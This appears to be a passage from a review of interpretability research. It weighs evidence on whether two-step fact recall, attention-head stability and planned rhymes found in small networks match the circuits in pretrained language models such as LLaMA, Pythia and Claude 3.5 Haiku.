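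Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers on sequences in which each of four symbols depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common. But in each network, a three-dimensional subspace of the 64 dimensions was enough to preserve accuracy. The subspaces of different networks were nearly at right angles to each other, yet their contents had a correlation of about 0.99 after the best linear matching. Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts each network's next state in its subspace from its current state. The eigenvalues of the matrix, which describe how it stretches or rotates vectors, matched those of the process that generated the sequences.

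This is good evidence that the networks held the same information, but weaker evidence that they computed it in the same way, because any linear encoding that keeps the four symbols distinct would give the same eigenvalues. On modular addition, three two-layer networks all learned to rotate numbers around circles, but used different sets of circles.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that two training runs of a two-layer transformer, or of the small language model Pythia-70m, learn the same features, but that the features line up only after rotating one network's vectors. A probe trained on one run would therefore need the same rotation before it could work on another. Results that identify particular weights or components should transfer less well.

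In the largest of these comparisons, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 26 different designs. They repeated the training 50 times for designs with two, four or eight layers and five times for those with 12. For each head in one model, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another model, and averaged this similarity over 100 prompts.

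Heads in the middle layers matched worst. In a design with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Allowing matches from other layers helped only slightly. The match also got worse on longer prompts. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than their neighbours. Training with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the other updates, made the heads considerably more stable.

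Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the attention heads, possibly because different sets of heads can divide the same work in different ways. Their measure compares only attention patterns, so it can't show whether two models use the same algorithm. Their results do suggest that a circuit diagram listing particular heads may not apply after retraining, especially if the important heads are in the middle layers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which compares four runs of a small language model, also found very similar large-scale structure, along with differences it could not explain.

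### Two-step recall in pretrained models

A motif is a general pattern, such as looking up a fact, storing the result and using it for the next lookup. A pretrained model and a small network can share a motif but carry it out with different circuits. Induction heads are the best candidate for a shared circuit, since the same pair of operations appears in small and large models. For longer chains of reasoning, most of the evidence is for shared motifs.

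Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the two-lookup motif in six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. A typical prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such questions from the Wikidata database, then removed those a model could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This excludes the easiest guesses, but a model could still have memorised the answer to the full question.

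They read each vector using Patchscopes. They inserted the vector into another prompt, which lists names with short descriptions, and let the model continue. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the vector as representing him. The table shows the results for correctly answered questions and, in brackets, the average layer at which the entity first became readable. The last column covers failed questions and comes from an experiment described below.

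| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Answer at the final position | Failures repaired there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% (8.9) | 73% (16.2) | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% (7.7) | 71% (16.9) | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% (8.9) | 74% (13.5) | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% (27.1) | 86% (30.7) | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (5.4) | 80% (14.1) | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% (5.0) | 77% (13.5) | 62% |

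In all six models, the bridge entity appears earlier than the answer and at the last token of the first hop. The small network trained on artificial facts also stored its bridge entity there. That token is the first position with access to everything the first lookup needs.

However, Patchscopes passes the vector through more layers of the model, which might finish a lookup that the original forward pass had not completed. The bridge entity may therefore have appeared later than the averages suggest. The method also misses many cases. It found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in fewer than half of the questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly.

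Biran and colleagues also tested whether information moves from "Imagine" to the final position. They blocked attention between the two positions in seven layers at a time, and also used two methods of reading the final position's vectors. At least one of the three methods gave a positive result in 78–97% of correctly answered questions. Blocking attention tests causation, but it would also have an effect if the final position used the song's title rather than John Lennon.

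In their account, the final position receives the bridge entity and then looks up the answer. But in LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, the bridge entity first became readable at the final position later, on average, than the answer did. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't refute the account, but a more direct route to the answer remains possible.

### Running out of layers

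The model answered some questions incorrectly even though it knew both facts separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that the first lookup had finished so late that the remaining layers did not contain the second fact. Isolated facts caused the same difficulty in the small network.

They tested the idea with back-patching. After a normal forward pass, they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and ran the rest of the model again. This let the information pass through the middle layers a second time, somewhat as in a looped transformer. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

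These percentages come from a lenient scoring rule, which counted a question as repaired if any combination of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, and some might have succeeded only because they disrupted the wrong answer. Inserting vectors from unrelated questions would show how often that happens. The direct evidence for lateness is mixed. In failed questions, the bridge entity appeared later on average in four of the six models, but by more than two layers only in the two LLaMA 3 models.

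LLaMA 3 70B has two and a half times as many layers as LLaMA 3 8B, but its bridge entity became readable about three times as deep. The larger model seems to have spread the early part of the computation over more layers, rather than finishing the first lookup early and leaving many layers for further steps. However, two-hop questions don't require more than two lookups, so they can't show how many steps the larger model could carry out.

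### Swapping Texas for California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the best-known test of an intermediate result in a production model. The test used Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin".

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a 30-million-feature replacement for the model's MLPs, in which many features correspond to recognisable concepts. They can graph which features influence which others on a single prompt. In one such graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

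The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model output something other than a capital. In the most informative test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model output "Sacramento".

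This resembles the test on the small network in which researchers moved a bridge entity from one question to another. But in that test the two questions asked about different relations, so inserting the bridge entity would have produced a different output from inserting the answer. Here both prompts ask for a capital, so Sacramento is both the answer to the Oakland prompt and the output expected from inserting California. A California feature that already contained the state's capital would therefore have had the same effect.

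A stricter test would take the California features from a prompt about something else, such as the state's largest city. If they still led to Sacramento, the capital would have to come from a second lookup. The simpler explanation, that the features already carried the capital, is less likely because Lindsey and colleagues had labelled them by the texts that activate them before measuring any effects. Still, the experiment is good evidence for an intermediate Texas step and somewhat weaker evidence for how the model gets from Texas to Austin.

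The attribution graph also provides little evidence about a shared circuit. The replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why a head reads from one position rather than another, which is often the central part of the explanation in small networks.

### Several routes to one answer

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route on the same prompt. Dallas and Austin often occur together in text, so a model could have learned to associate them without going through Texas. The successful swap suggests that the two-step route can outweigh the shortcut, at least when researchers set the features to artificial strengths, but it doesn't measure how much each route contributes to the normal answer.

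Biran and colleagues expect that there are other routes besides the one they traced. Memorised answers are also harder to rule out in pretrained language models than in artificial tasks.

Another problem is that the published cases were selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that these cases are successes, and that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. A clear two-step graph therefore shows that the mechanism exists, but not how often the model relies on it. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku with much more capable models, which may use shortcuts differently.

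### Intermediate results at other positions

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses something like the tree network's register tokens when it writes a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at the line break, the final word changed. The same change at other positions had no effect, which is strong causal evidence that the model stored its plan at the line break. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

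The line break resembles a register because its own token carries little information and later positions read what the model stored there. But it holds a target word rather than part of a path, and the experiment doesn't show a sequence of lookups leading to that word, so the resemblance is more in storage than in search. The recalled numbers at filler positions in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are another example of such storage.

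Reasoning over statements in the prompt is closer to path-finding, because the model doesn't have to recall any facts. *A Implies B* (2024) studies a standard propositional logic problem in models with up to 27 billion parameters and assigns different roles to different groups of components. These roles fit the general pattern of finding, moving and combining information. But matching roles wouldn't show that the heads use the same queries and keys as a small network, or that they can repeat a lookup from layer to layer.

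Schiffman compares more models, but on a task with a shorter chain of reasoning. To complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to", a model must detect that Tom appears twice and then output the other name. Schiffman reports that six models, from GPT-2 Small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, pass the necessary information through small subspaces at two places. A linear map between the two places transfers from one model family to another.

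This is some of the best evidence that different pretrained models share a multi-stage computation. As before, the shared part is a relation between subspaces, not a list of matching heads.

However, the entity-tracking study mentioned earlier found no step-by-step updating in language models. A model that stores intermediate results to solve one kind of multi-step problem may therefore solve another kind differently.

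### From synthetic tasks to ordinary training

A circuit from a small network may not carry over to a language model even if its motif does. The tree network can use every layer after the first for the same lookup, whereas a language model must use its layers for many tasks at once and also identify the task from the prompt. It might start climbing only after several layers, or start immediately and discard the result if the task turns out to be different. Either would make a climb hard to recognise from the layer numbers in the tree network.

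Ordinary text also lacks the fixed format of the edge lists. A name may span several tokens, and the words that connect two facts can appear anywhere. The early layers have to combine this information before anything like a deduction head could use it.

Training a pretrained model on a synthetic task gives only partial evidence about what it learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning sometimes reuses circuits from pretraining, so the permutation algorithms might reflect something the models had already learned. Pretraining also affected which algorithm Pythia used, which is compatible with this. But fine-tuning supplied the correct order after every permutation, which could have taught the models the method from scratch.

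A more direct test for path-finding would be to give an existing language model short edge lists, without further training, and apply the interchange intervention described for the tree network. If the model continued from the inserted node, that would show it uses the same motif. Establishing that the two models share a circuit would also require finding the heads that match each node with the end of its incoming edge, and showing that disabling them stops the climb.
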